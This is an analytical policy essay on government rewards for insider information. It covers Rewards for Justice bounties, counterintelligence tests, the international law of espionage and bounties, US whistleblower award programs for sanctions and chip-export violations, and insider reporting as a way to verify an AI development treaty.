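Fear of punishment probably matters more to an insider than the cash does. He also has to consider that the recruiter may be working for his own government. In March 2026 a mock recruitment advertisement for sabotage work in the Urals drew the attention of 28,000 people, according to Life.ru's *На Урале в рамках эксперимента за три часа нашли 10 потенциальных диверсантов*. Of these, 176 entered an anonymous chat, and 46 refused to take part once they learned the work was illegal. The organizers identified 10 potential saboteurs, and officials warned people who had agreed to carry out tasks.

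An insider who receives a recruitment message that might be a test is safer reporting it than ignoring it, because a loyal person would report it whether or not the recruiter was real. This is true only if the insider trusts the security service. An engineer who thinks he will lose his clearance over any foreign contact has good reason to delete the message. The service may also ask someone who reports a message to keep writing to the recruiter, and the foreign agency would then receive whatever the service wanted it to believe.

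A public offer puts less pressure than a private message on people who do not want to respond. An engineer who sees an RFJ advertisement, or reads about the CIA's video in AFP's *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026), has received no personal approach and has nothing to report. A private message forces even a loyal engineer to choose between hiding it and risking an investigation by reporting it. A government that messages 50 engineers in the hope of recruiting one puts the other 49 in that position.

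### Who actually reports

More than 800 people received national awards for reporting threats to China's security between 2019 and November 2026, according to Global Times' *More than 800 people honored for reporting activities endangering national security* (2026). That is about 100 a year, far below the nearly 5,000 tips that Beijing alone reportedly received in one year. Most of the tips could still have been true, because local bureaus may have paid other informants and a true report does not always earn a national award.

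The people the ministry singled out included a ride-hailing driver whose passenger was secretly photographing a sensitive site, fishermen who pulled surveillance devices from the sea, and a student who reported someone selling state secrets. None is described as an insider who turned down a foreign offer, though reports from insiders may be too sensitive to publicize. Still, the examples suggest that much of the threat to a foreign government's source comes from people around him, who can report what they notice at little risk to themselves.

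Official cases also leave out approaches that nobody reported and reports that came to nothing. Luo's story ends with a foreign agent identified, but the ministry has little reason to publish one about a driver who mistakenly reported a tourist. Russian conviction figures have a similar gap. *История государственной измены, шпионажа и государственной тайны в современной России*, a report by the Russian lawyers' group Team 29, counted about 100 people convicted of treason or espionage from 1997 to 2017. Anyone who confessed in time and went free would not appear in that total, and the count ended before Russia widened its treason laws.

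Some evidence suggests that people have used the idea of a reward against innocent people. CNN reported in 2022 that Chinese nationalists called critical commentators "walking 500k", meaning that each was a foreign agent worth 500,000 yuan to whoever reported them. The nationalists also reported the commentators' accounts to censors, who deleted the accounts. These complaints were about opinions and mostly did not go through the ministry's hotline, so they do not show how often people report engineers for innocent conversations with foreigners. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many reports the ministry dismissed and whether the people named in them kept their jobs.

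## Testing an offer against international law

An insider who answers a foreign reward offer may commit a serious crime under Chinese or Russian law, but whether the state making the offer breaches international law is a separate question. States owe each other duties under treaties and customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. No treaty deals specifically with rewards for information on another state's weapons, and no international court is known to have ruled on such a reward. Lawyers therefore have to reason from rules about spying, territory, intervention, immunity and war, and they disagree about several of these rules.

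### Whether peacetime spying is unlawful

The traditional view is that spying in peacetime breaks the law of the country spied on but not international law. *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* calls this the long-standing understanding, apart from recent disputes about human rights. *The Legality of International Espionage* concludes that states may spy on each other's officials, soldiers, scientists and researchers, because treaties do not forbid it and every state does it. Diplomats are the exception. On this view, RFJ may pay an Iranian physicist for his knowledge.

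Critics reply that a common practice is not automatically lawful. For custom to permit a practice, states must engage in it believing they are entitled to, and other states must have a chance to object. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden*, drawing on Navarrete and Buchan's *Out of the Legal Wilderness* (2019), argues that secret conduct gives other states no such chance, so centuries of secret spying cannot have created an exception for spying. If this argument is right, a lawyer has to check each operation against the ordinary rules, such as those protecting territory. Leiden Security and Global Affairs also sets out the opposing argument that states that catch spies rarely accuse the sending state of breaking international law, and that their silence shows acceptance.

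Both arguments concern secret spying, but RFJ publishes its offers. Other governments can see them and object, as Araghchi did in November 2026. One protest weakens the claim that every state accepts the practice, though it does not create a prohibition. The United States could answer that RFJ has advertised openly since 1984, but to prove acceptance it would need a record of which governments objected and on what grounds.

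Lubin (2020), in *The Liberty to Spy*, argues that international law applies to how states gather intelligence, and proposes a framework based partly on moral philosophy and intelligence ethics. Under such a framework, looking for a hidden bomb should be easier to defend than stealing a commercial design. Lawyers have still not settled whether espionage is lawful. The announcement of Harvard Law School's *Book Talk* (2026) on Lubin's later book describes this as one of the field's most vexing questions.

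### An advertisement that crosses a border

A state most clearly violates another's territory by sending its own people there. In 1946 British warships swept mines from Albanian waters, partly to obtain them as evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected the need for evidence as an excuse and ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. By the same reasoning, an American team that slipped into Pickaxe Mountain to test Iran's denials would violate Iran's sovereignty.

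RFJ only sends a message. Governments have broadcast to each other's citizens for a century, and posting on X does not require an American official to enter Iran. Some governments, including France and the Netherlands, think a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without physical entry. Britain has denied that such a separate rule applies in cyberspace. Even governments that accept the rule usually look for damage or interference with a government function, and an advertisement by itself causes neither.

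Iran has a better argument based on the limits on police work abroad. A state may not enforce its laws on another's territory without permission, so its police may not collect evidence there on their own authority. Switzerland makes it a crime to perform official acts there for a foreign state without authorization. In 2007 its government refused to let prosecutors pursue that offense in the case of the Tinners, the engineers who had helped the CIA. When RFJ pays for evidence that leads to an arrest, it arguably gets private people to do abroad what American police may not do themselves.

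This argument becomes stronger if RFJ gives an informant instructions. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which courts often treat as customary international law, a state is responsible for what a private person does on its instructions. An engineer who writes to RFJ on her own initiative acts for herself. If RFJ then asks her to photograph the lowest level of a tunnel, Iran could say that the United States is now collecting intelligence inside Iran. RFJ would be legally safer if it accepted what informants already knew and gave them no assignments.

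### How much pressure amounts to intervention

The leading case on intervention is *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986 after Nicaragua complained about American support for armed rebels. A state intervenes unlawfully if it coerces another state on matters that the other state is free to decide for itself. Arming the rebels clearly met this test, but the Court did not treat cuts in aid, a smaller sugar quota or a trade embargo as unlawful intervention. Offering rewards for information seems less coercive than an embargo.

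However, the Court never defined coercion, and *On Coercion in International Law* (2019) found no accepted definition in later judgments or scholarship. *Revisiting Coercion* (2023) quotes the US Defense Department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, calling the concept "undertheorized and underdeveloped", and proposes two models of it. Under the extortion model, a state makes a demand and threatens or inflicts harm to make another state comply. Under the control model, a state makes no demand but takes away another state's ability to carry out its choice.

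An offer of a reward for information on Iran's nuclear sites contains no demand, so it does not fit the extortion model unless Washington adds one, for example by promising to withdraw the reward once inspectors return. The control model fits a little better, because a government that cannot keep its engineers quiet has lost some control over its program, although Iran can still build a centrifuge hall after a technician has described it.

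An offer is easier to call coercive if it is meant to slow a rival's weapons work by turning the rival's security service against its own staff. Several governments consider intention when they judge coercion, so a document like the White House record of Admiral Radford's plan to leave the Soviets unsure which pilots they could trust would help the other side's lawyers argue that an offer was coercive.

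The target's own commitments also matter. The International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. A conventional missile program may therefore be the target's own affair, as may an AI laboratory that no agreement restricts. But Iran agreed not to make nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, argues that even coercive measures generally cannot be prohibited intervention if they enforce an existing legal obligation, though they may break other rules. This argument supports a reward for information about a hidden weapon better than one for information about the whole nuclear program, because the treaty lets Iran use nuclear energy peacefully. The November 2026 offer did not distinguish between the two.

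Iran could cite a less well-known part of the Nicaragua judgment. The United States had accused Nicaragua of breaking promises to the Organization of American States. The Court found no binding promise, but added that only the organization could have monitored one, and that the United States could hardly have enforced one by methods unavailable to the organization. Iran could make the same argument about its safeguards agreement, which it made with the IAEA. The argument is weaker for Iran's promise not to build a bomb, which it made to all parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States.

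An offer can also be unfriendly but lawful. Even in a case about a treaty of friendship, the Court distinguished unfriendly acts from acts that defeat the treaty's purpose. A target that cannot prove a breach can still expel diplomats or cancel talks. The target will rarely get a ruling, because the Court needs both states' consent to hear a case. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s and announced in 2018 that it was ending its friendship treaty with Iran.

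### Diplomats and officials with immunity

An offer becomes much harder to defend if a diplomat makes it in person. Article 41 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires diplomats to respect the host country's laws and not to interfere in its internal affairs. Article 3 lets them gather information, but only by lawful means. An American diplomat in Beijing who pays an engineer for state secrets breaks Chinese law and therefore the convention. China can expel him but cannot prosecute him unless the United States waives his immunity. In its 1980 judgment on Iran's seizure of the American embassy, the International Court of Justice described spying by embassy staff as an abuse of their functions and pointed to expulsion as the remedy.

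The diplomat owes these duties to the host country. The United States has no embassy in Tehran, so its diplomats are more likely to meet an Iranian trader in Dubai, where an unlawful approach would breach their duties to the United Arab Emirates. An embassy that advertises rewards with the host's agreement, as the United States has done in the Philippines, does not breach Article 41.

The insider may also be a diplomat. *The Legality of International Espionage* treats spying on diplomats, their families and their employees as prohibited. The Vienna Convention protects an embassy's archives wherever they are. A reward for account books from a North Korean embassy is therefore more legally doubtful than one for the same figures from a shell company.

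Naming senior officials raises a separate problem of immunity. In its 2002 Arrest Warrant judgment, the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium had violated the immunity of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's foreign minister by issuing a warrant for him and circulating it abroad, although nobody had arrested him. The Court held that serving foreign ministers, like heads of state and government, have full immunity from foreign criminal courts.

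If RFJ offered money for the arrest of a serving foreign minister, his government could argue that the offer served the same purpose as Belgium's warrant. The State Department could reply that a warrant orders officials to act, while nobody has to respond to an offer. A later judgment supports this reply. In 2008 the Court decided that France had not violated the immunity of Djibouti's president by inviting him to testify, because the invitation did not compel him. The offer alone would probably be lawful, but arresting him would not be. RFJ's offers on Iran's leaders are easier to defend because they pay for identification or location rather than arrest.

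The United States sometimes denies that the target holds the office that would give him immunity. It offered a reward for Nicolás Maduro's arrest while he governed Venezuela, but it did not recognize him as president. It cannot make that argument about Iran's foreign minister, whose immunity does not depend on diplomatic relations between the two countries. Most officers named by Rewards for Justice, such as a drone commander, lack a foreign minister's full immunity, though they may have narrower immunity for official acts.

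### Paying for an address and paying for a death

Buying information is easier to justify in wartime. Article 24 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 permits measures necessary to learn about the enemy and its country. The Lieber Institute's *International Law and Intelligence Gathering* notes that treaties and custom provide a basis for espionage during armed conflict. An offer to pay for the location of missile stores would therefore be lawful as a way of gathering intelligence, even if the paying state had started the war illegally.

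Article 23 forbids killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Under the US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare, this bans putting a price on an enemy's head or offering a reward for him "dead or alive". By that standard, the Iranian army's bounty on American soldiers is unlawful. Soldiers may lawfully kill each other in combat, but a public bounty also invites a cook or a driver to murder someone who trusts him.

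A bounty for a death gives the person collecting it a reason to refuse a surrender. By contrast, when an informant sells an address, the military still decides what to do there. It can watch the house, call for surrender or conclude that an attack would kill too many neighbors. In Mosul in 2003, American soldiers called on the people in the house to come out before the fighting that killed Saddam Hussein's sons.

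Paying only for an address does not make a later attack lawful. According to an essay at Just Security, a state may sometimes lawfully target enemy leaders in war, but this does not excuse any separate violation of the law. Mojtaba Khamenei could be a lawful target because he commands Iran's forces. On the day RFJ advertised for information on his whereabouts, the US defense secretary said he was "wounded and likely disfigured", according to CBS News. The law protects a wounded enemy who can no longer defend himself and commits no hostile act, but probably not a wounded commander who is still giving orders.

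Scientists are harder to target lawfully. Lawyers generally regard a civilian who designs weapons as still protected from attack, although some think that unusually important weapons work can make him a lawful target. If the State Department bought a physicist's home address and gave it to an ally, knowing that the ally would unlawfully bomb the house, the United States could share responsibility for the attack. Passing on an address for a killing would be even harder to defend in peacetime, when the wartime permission to kill enemy fighters does not apply.

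### A treaty that protects satellites

A government might defend paid informants as a form of verification by calling them national technical means, which several arms control treaties protect. The model for this protection is Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. Its first paragraph requires each side to use its national technical means in line with generally recognized principles of international law. The second forbids interference with the other side's means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1", and the third forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification by those means.

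The treaty does not define these means, but the wording fits machines better than people. In its letter sending the treaty to President Nixon, the US State Department (1972) wrote of "systems" and gave interference with a satellite in orbit as an example of what the second paragraph would prohibit. It also said that the first paragraph would not require either side to change how it already operated such systems. If the clause had protected informants, the United States and the Soviet Union would have agreed not to arrest each other's spies.

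Neither government behaved that way. In 1986, while the treaty was in force, the Soviet Union executed Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who had given the CIA secrets about military radars. The United States is not known to have called his arrest a breach of the treaty. The ban on concealment would not have helped him either, because it covered measures against technical means such as satellites, not secrecy laws that stop an engineer from talking. The United States left the treaty on June 13, 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, so it no longer applies.

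The question came up again when states negotiated the nuclear test ban treaty in the 1990s. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), some delegations used "national technical means" only for satellites and monitoring stations. Others included intercepted communications, and the broadest definition also included whistleblowers, leaks and spies. The United States insisted on admitting information that states had gathered themselves, arguing that a cheating state could more easily plan around a monitoring network whose limits everyone knew. China and Pakistan objected that only a few states had such means. They also feared that a treaty accepting one kind of national technical means would help legitimize espionage, in which Western countries were more advanced.

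The final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets a government support an inspection request with technical information from national technical means if it obtained the information in line with international law. Russia understood that condition to exclude espionage. Iran's declaration, in the UN Treaty Collection's *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires*, states that national technical means should not include information from espionage or human sources. China declared that it accepts verification under the treaty but opposes the use of spies or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty. These declarations do not bind other governments. Iran, China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) lists it as not in force.

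Human sources are therefore probably not national technical means. An informant might smuggle out a soil sample, which is technical information, but the government using it would still have to show that it was obtained lawfully. The government could more easily use the informant's tip to aim a satellite and then present the photographs. At least 30 of the 51 members of the test ban's Executive Council would have to approve an inspection, and photographs would probably persuade more of them than an anonymous witness would.

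The IAEA has used information from governments without giving it this label. Its November 2011 report on possible weapons work in Iran drew on material from more than ten member states, though Iran dismissed the allegations as fabricated. A treaty body can therefore receive a tip even when nothing in the treaty protects the person who sent it. If the drafters of an AI treaty wanted to protect informants, they would have to do so explicitly.

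### Lawful to buy and treason to sell

Under the Hague Regulations, an act can be lawful for the state that benefits from it but criminal for the person who does it. An army may use spies, and the enemy may punish those it catches after trying them. The law on peacetime spying is similar. *Cyber-espionage in international law*, as described by IndiePubs, argues that international law neither prohibits such spying nor authorizes it, because the target remains free to resist. The United States may therefore owe Iran no duty to refrain from buying a secret from an Iranian citizen, but Iran has no duty to allow the sale.

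Revealing possible wrongdoing by the state is not necessarily a defense to a charge of disclosing secrets. A former Australian intelligence officer known as Witness K helped expose Australia's alleged bugging of Timor-Leste's government during oil and gas negotiations. He pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiring to reveal secret information and received a suspended sentence. An Iranian engineer who exposed a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have no better claim to immunity in Iran, and an Iranian court would probably treat him far more harshly.

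Human rights law limits how a state may punish an informant. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids torture and requires a fair trial. It binds Iran and Russia, but China has signed it without ratifying it. The covenant restricts the death penalty to "the most serious crimes", which the UN Human Rights Committee reads as intentional killing. On that reading, Iran may imprison a convicted spy but not execute him, though the committee cannot enforce its view. The covenant's right to freedom of expression gives an informant little protection, because states may restrict it for national security.

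The paying state's duties to the informant are less clear. The committee thinks a state must respect and protect the lives of people abroad whom its activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. That could cover an informant whose message RFJ handled carelessly. The United States rejects this reading and says the covenant applies only to people who are within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

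Under the Refugee Convention of 1951, an informant who escapes qualifies as a refugee only if he has a well-founded fear of persecution because of his race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. An ordinary trial for selling secrets does not count as persecution, even if the secrets were important. His claim is stronger if he disclosed a weapon because he opposed it, or if his government would punish him more severely because it sees him as a political enemy. The prospect of such punishment may qualify even someone who only wanted $5 million. An informant can also become a refugee after leaving his country, for example if his government discovers his message while he is at a conference abroad.

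The Refugee Convention excludes people when there is serious reason to think they have committed certain grave crimes, which could affect a smuggler or someone who helped to use banned weapons. But the Convention against Torture forbids its parties to send anyone, whatever they have done, to a country where they face a real risk of torture. European states also may not return someone to face execution. Extradition treaties commonly exempt treason and espionage as political offenses, but a government can instead seek the person's extradition for an ordinary crime such as fraud.

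None of this gets him across the border. He can ask for asylum only after reaching another country or its border, and no general rule entitles him to refuge in an embassy. If he reaches an embassy, the local police may not enter it without permission, but the host government does not have to let him travel to the airport.

### Ten offers and the objections to them

| Scenario | Strongest objection | How settled the law is |
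|---|---|---|
| RFJ advertises from Washington for facts about a weapon that a treaty forbids | It encourages people to commit crimes in their own country | Unsettled, but most arguments favor the paying state |
| RFJ makes the same offer for a program that no treaty limits | The rival is free to run the program | Unsettled; the answer depends mainly on coercion |
| The paying state intends the offer to disrupt the rival's workforce | The aim is to take away control of the program | Unsettled, with a stronger case for the rival |
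| RFJ tells an insider what to photograph | He now acts for the United States inside the rival's territory | Responsibility for instructed acts is settled; the legality of the spying is not |
| A diplomat secretly pays a local engineer for state secrets | He breaks the host's law and Article 41 | Settled; the host may expel him |
| A state offers money for the arrest of a serving foreign minister | He has full immunity from foreign criminal courts | Settled for the arrest, but not for the offer |
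| A state at war pays for a military commander's location | The commander may be wounded and defenseless, or an attack may kill too many civilians | Gathering the information is lawful; each attack needs its own assessment |
| A state at war pays for a weapons scientist's home address | He is probably a civilian | Disputed for scientists with an unusually important role |
| A state pays for an enemy "dead or alive" | It rewards treacherous killing and discourages accepting a surrender | Largely settled against the offer |
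| A state arrests an informant although a treaty protects national technical means | The informant was helping to verify the treaty | Fairly settled in favor of the arresting state, unless the treaty also protects people |

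## Using regulators' awards for sanctions and export-control violations

Many objections to RFJ's offers arise because the United States is paying for another state's secrets. American regulators avoid some of these objections by paying for evidence that a company broke American law. The award is usually 10 to 30 percent of the penalty they collect.

The company does not have to be American, but the United States must be able to make it pay. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange founded in China, agreed in 2023 to pay more than $4 billion for breaking American financial laws, including sanctions. The United States had leverage because Binance had served American customers and prosecutors had charged its founder. But a shell company in Dandong with no dollar assets can ignore an American fine.

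### The Treasury's unfinished program

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, runs the program most relevant to weapons finance. Congress created the program in its present form in 2020. In 2022 Congress extended it to sanctions violations, guaranteed successful informants at least 10 percent and set up a fund to pay them. FinCEN also wants the program to cover violations of the limits on American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum computing, according to Akin Gump's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives and Anti-Retaliation Protections*.

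FinCEN proposed detailed rules on April 1, 2026. To qualify for an award, a tip would have to lead to penalties of more than $1 million (McGuireWoods, 2026). If the government collected $15 million or less, FinCEN would normally pay the full 30 percent of the amount collected, according to FindKnowDo's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program for AML and Sanctions Violations*. Someone whose tip brought in $15 million could therefore expect $4.5 million, while someone whose tip brought in $20 million might receive only $2 million. FinCEN could fix this disparity by applying the 30 percent rate to the first $15 million of every case.

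FinCEN opened an online portal for tips in February 2026, but it will not process or pay awards until the program's rules are final, and they were still only proposed on November 30, according to Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026). A banker who reported sanctions evasion in early 2023 could therefore still be waiting for an award almost four years later.

In September 2026, FinCEN nevertheless asked for tips on sanctions violations by Iran's proxies and the people who help them, according to Newsroom America. Two months later it identified about $14.7 billion in potentially Iran-linked transactions since January 2025, many involving networks in the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and Singapore. RFJ also offers money for information on the Revolutionary Guards' finances, so a clerk in Dubai may be able to choose between the two programs. He would do better with FinCEN if a large bank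 knowingly handled the payments, and with RFJ if the money went through a currency dealer who would close his business rather than pay a fine.

### Forfeited money and false accounts

The Justice Department began a three-year pilot program to reward reports of corporate crime in August 2024. The program initially covered crimes involving financial institutions, foreign and domestic bribery, and fraud against private health insurers. In May 2025 the department added several subjects, including sanctions offenses, customs fraud and support for terrorism. The department may pay up to 30 percent of the first $100 million that it confiscates, after compensating victims, and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million. The confiscated sum must exceed $1 million, and the department guarantees no minimum award.

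The pilot pays awards from forfeited property, which FinCEN must exclude when it calculates an award. This matters in North Korean cases, which often end in forfeiture rather than a fine. If the department won its claim to $7.74 million linked to the banker Sim Hyon-sop, an informant could receive 30 percent, or about $2.3 million, but only if the tip concerned a company's crime and met the other conditions. The $940,000 that a judge ordered forfeited in another North Korean case in November 2026 is just below the pilot's threshold.

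In October 2026 the department started a separate program that pays $10,000 to $30,000 once prosecutors have filed and unsealed charges. Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026) says the department wanted to fill a "critical gap", because many programs pay only after a case is finally resolved. The new program covers fraud in health care and government benefits, so it would not pay someone for reporting a missile supplier. A similar early payment would be useful in sanctions cases, where an informant may need money to relocate long before a bank settles.

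The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, also pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when the total exceeds $1 million. The informant has to show that someone broke securities law, for example by hiding illegal sales from investors or bribing a foreign official, because the SEC cannot pay for a sanctions violation alone. Companies that report to the SEC must also disclose certain dealings with Iran, and with anyone the United States has sanctioned for spreading weapons of mass destruction. An accountant who knows that his employer left such a dealing out of its annual report may have a case for the SEC as well as for FinCEN. If the SEC wins its own case, it can also pay a share of what prosecutors collect using the same information.

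### What a $20 million penalty pays

For an employee who reports that her bank has been moving money for North Korea, the table compares an award of 10 to 30 percent with RFJ's $5 million offer.

| Result of the tip | Percentage award | RFJ |
|---|---|---|
| The bank pays a $20 million penalty and closes the accounts | $2 million to $6 million | Up to $5 million |
| The government fines the bank $20 million, but it collapses after paying $5 million | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Up to $5 million |
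| The accounts close and the network loses its money, but nobody pays a penalty | Nothing | Up to $5 million |
| The bank pays $20 million for old transactions, but the network has already moved elsewhere | $2 million to $6 million | Probably nothing |

The percentage award depends on how much the violator can pay, which may have little to do with how much the weapons program loses. The employee may have done North Korea more damage in the third row than in the fourth, but only RFJ could reward her for it.

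The employee would give up some certainty by choosing RFJ. If FinCEN's program works as Congress intended, she can calculate a minimum award once she knows the penalty. She can also appeal to a federal court if FinCEN or the SEC refuses to pay her at all. RFJ could decide her tip was worth $50,000, and she could not appeal.

Established programs pay large sums. In September 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, announced 10 awards totaling more than $150 million, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026). RFJ took decades to pay out that much. But the commission deals with firms that have money and want to keep trading in the United States, and neither is true of many procurement networks.

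### A reward for reporting smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told a congressional hearing that smugglers were getting around the restrictions, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. A member of Congress said that the department had only 11 officers abroad checking where exports had gone.

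Even when investigators find a chip that has been diverted in violation of export controls, they may struggle to punish the seller. Criminal penalties require a willful violation, and Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that the company acted knowingly. An outside research firm discovered that a chip from the Chinese company Huawei appeared to have been made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but by then millions of chips had reached China. Someone inside a company could reveal such sales earlier and provide emails showing that the company knew about them.

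The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would have the Commerce Department pay for this kind of evidence. It covers all violations of the main export-control law, not only those involving chips. Awards would be 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected, with no minimum fine required. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would then have to update the informant at least every 90 days. People could report anonymously, though the department could require a name before paying.

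IAPS's *Issue Brief* argues that the program would probably pay for itself through new penalties. Recent fines suggest that most awards would be modest. BIS imposed about $108 million in civil penalties in 53 cases in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Cadence Design Systems accounted for $95 million of that. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000, and the award for a penalty of that size would be $25,000 to $75,000.

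The Cadence case also shows what the bill could add to RFJ. Cadence supplied chip-design tools to Chinese organizations that BIS described as significant to modernizing China's nuclear weapons. RFJ's nuclear route does not cover China's arsenal, but under the bill an employee who exposed those sales could have earned $9.5 million to $28.5 million. The equipment maker Applied Materials later agreed to pay $252 million in another case. Even a 10 percent award from that settlement would exceed RFJ's ordinary $25 million ceiling.

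A gap in the bill could leave a good informant without an award. The bill describes a program for tips that lead to fines or the forfeiture of property, but its payment clause mentions only fines. If a freight agent's tip let customs officers seize a container of chips but nobody paid a fine, the agent would apparently receive nothing.

The government can also punish a company without fining it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had added Megaspeed to its Entity List that month. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-center company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Exporters need a license to sell controlled goods to a listed company, so a listing can hurt the company more than a fine. But an informant whose tip led to a listing would earn nothing for it under the bill. Congress could solve both problems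 by adding a fixed payment for a seizure or a listing.

The bill was not law at the start of December 2026. A House committee approved a companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its version unanimously in May, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The full House is not known to have voted on either bill. In June, Representative Thomas Kean's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding the text to the annual defense bill.

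In November lawmakers pressed to include several other chip bills in the final defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) named three, and Lau and colleagues named a fourth, but neither listed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. Congress was still negotiating the defense bill, which will expire if it is not enacted before January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act faces the same deadline, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

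### Which insiders each design reaches

Bank compliance staff are well placed to inform FinCEN because they see suspicious payments and any order from a manager to ignore them. Akin Gump wrote that, under the proposed rules, they would generally have to wait 120 days before they could qualify for an award. The chip bill has a similar rule for compliance employees, who can skip the wait if the company is obstructing an investigation or if they need to stop "significant financial harm". A compliance officer who learns that chips will ship to a weapons laboratory next week may not fit either exception, because the danger is military rather than financial. Congress should add an exception for preventing harm to national security.

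Freight agents can use the chip bill if they know a company changed the destination on its papers to avoid export controls. They would do better with RFJ if the shipper has no money but the cargo belongs to a network that RFJ aims to disrupt.

**Chip resellers** know who really bought the chips, but they may have taken part in the smuggling. The bill does not list an informant's guilt among the factors that determine an award. It bars awards for information obtained by breaking American criminal law, and the department might apply that bar to a smuggler who learned about the scheme by taking part. FinCEN would consider the informant's guilt when setting the award percentage. No award would protect a reseller from prosecution.

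**State scientists** are the hardest to reach. A regulator has no use for a warhead design or an account of an AI training run unless it helps prove that a company broke the law. The SEC's rules also exclude people who learned the information while working for a foreign government. The chip bill has no such exclusion, so a scientist at a Chinese state laboratory could report the serial numbers of smuggled chips. But the chips would be his government's equipment, and Chinese investigators might treat their serial numbers as a state secret.

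An employee of a private supplier can often avoid that problem. A sales manager in Malaysia, for example, could use invoices, delivery addresses and messages between colleagues to show that her company sold 500 servers to a false customer, even if she doesn't know what the real buyer did with them. The SEC has long paid people like her. In 2014, it paid more than $30 million to one informant living abroad.

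### The law where the informant lives

Sending commercial evidence can still be dangerous. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people in China from giving data stored there, secret or not, to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, from the same year, forbids individuals and organizations from helping carry out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory. A salesman in Shenzhen who sent his employer's invoices to FinCEN could be accused of breaking both laws, and of espionage if officials decided the invoices concerned national security.

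The chip bill could add to that danger, because it would let the Commerce Department share an informant's identity with American national security agencies and foreign police. Foreign police would have to give whatever assurances of confidentiality the department considered appropriate. Even so, a Chinese prosecutor could cite the information-sharing clause as evidence that a report to the Commerce Department was also a report to American intelligence.

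Friendly countries have secrecy laws too. Switzerland makes it a crime to reveal business secrets to a foreign government, so a Swiss bank employee should see a lawyer before copying a file. American law also may not protect people abroad who are dismissed for reporting. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the SEC program's protection against retaliation did not apply abroad. It rejected a claim by Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer for Siemens in China, who said the company had punished him for objecting to suspected bribes to officials in North Korea and China.

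The chip bill's job protections include reinstatement and double back pay, and the bill expressly allows foreigners to receive awards. It does not specify whether the job protections apply outside the United States, so a court could rule that they do not. It also offers no visa or help with relocation. A salesman in Shenzhen would need a safe way out of China before sending invoices as evidence, and his share of the fine might not arrive for years.

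## Judging a national bounty for a rival's AI insiders

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, an engineer at a law-abiding Chinese AI laboratory might be the best witness to whether China was complying. She would have no evidence that an American regulator could use to impose a fine, and Congress has not authorized RFJ to pay for an account of her work. Washington could try to reach her with a national bounty, but its usefulness for verification would depend on what Washington asked her for and who else would believe her answer.

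### What an engineer could reveal

Neither a satellite photograph nor a count of the chips in a data center shows what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records its chips' work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. An operator could record false jobs. Inspectors could catch some of them by rerunning a sample, but both governments would have to trust the computers used for the reruns. Power readings would probably not expose a state that was disguising its work. The engineer who scheduled the jobs would know which entries were false, and might also know whether the laboratory had given outside evaluators the model it really used.

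Counting chips inside China would miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The United States tightened its rules on remote access in November 2026, which may reduce the rentals or make them harder to detect. Someone who books the foreign servers would know which laboratory uses them.

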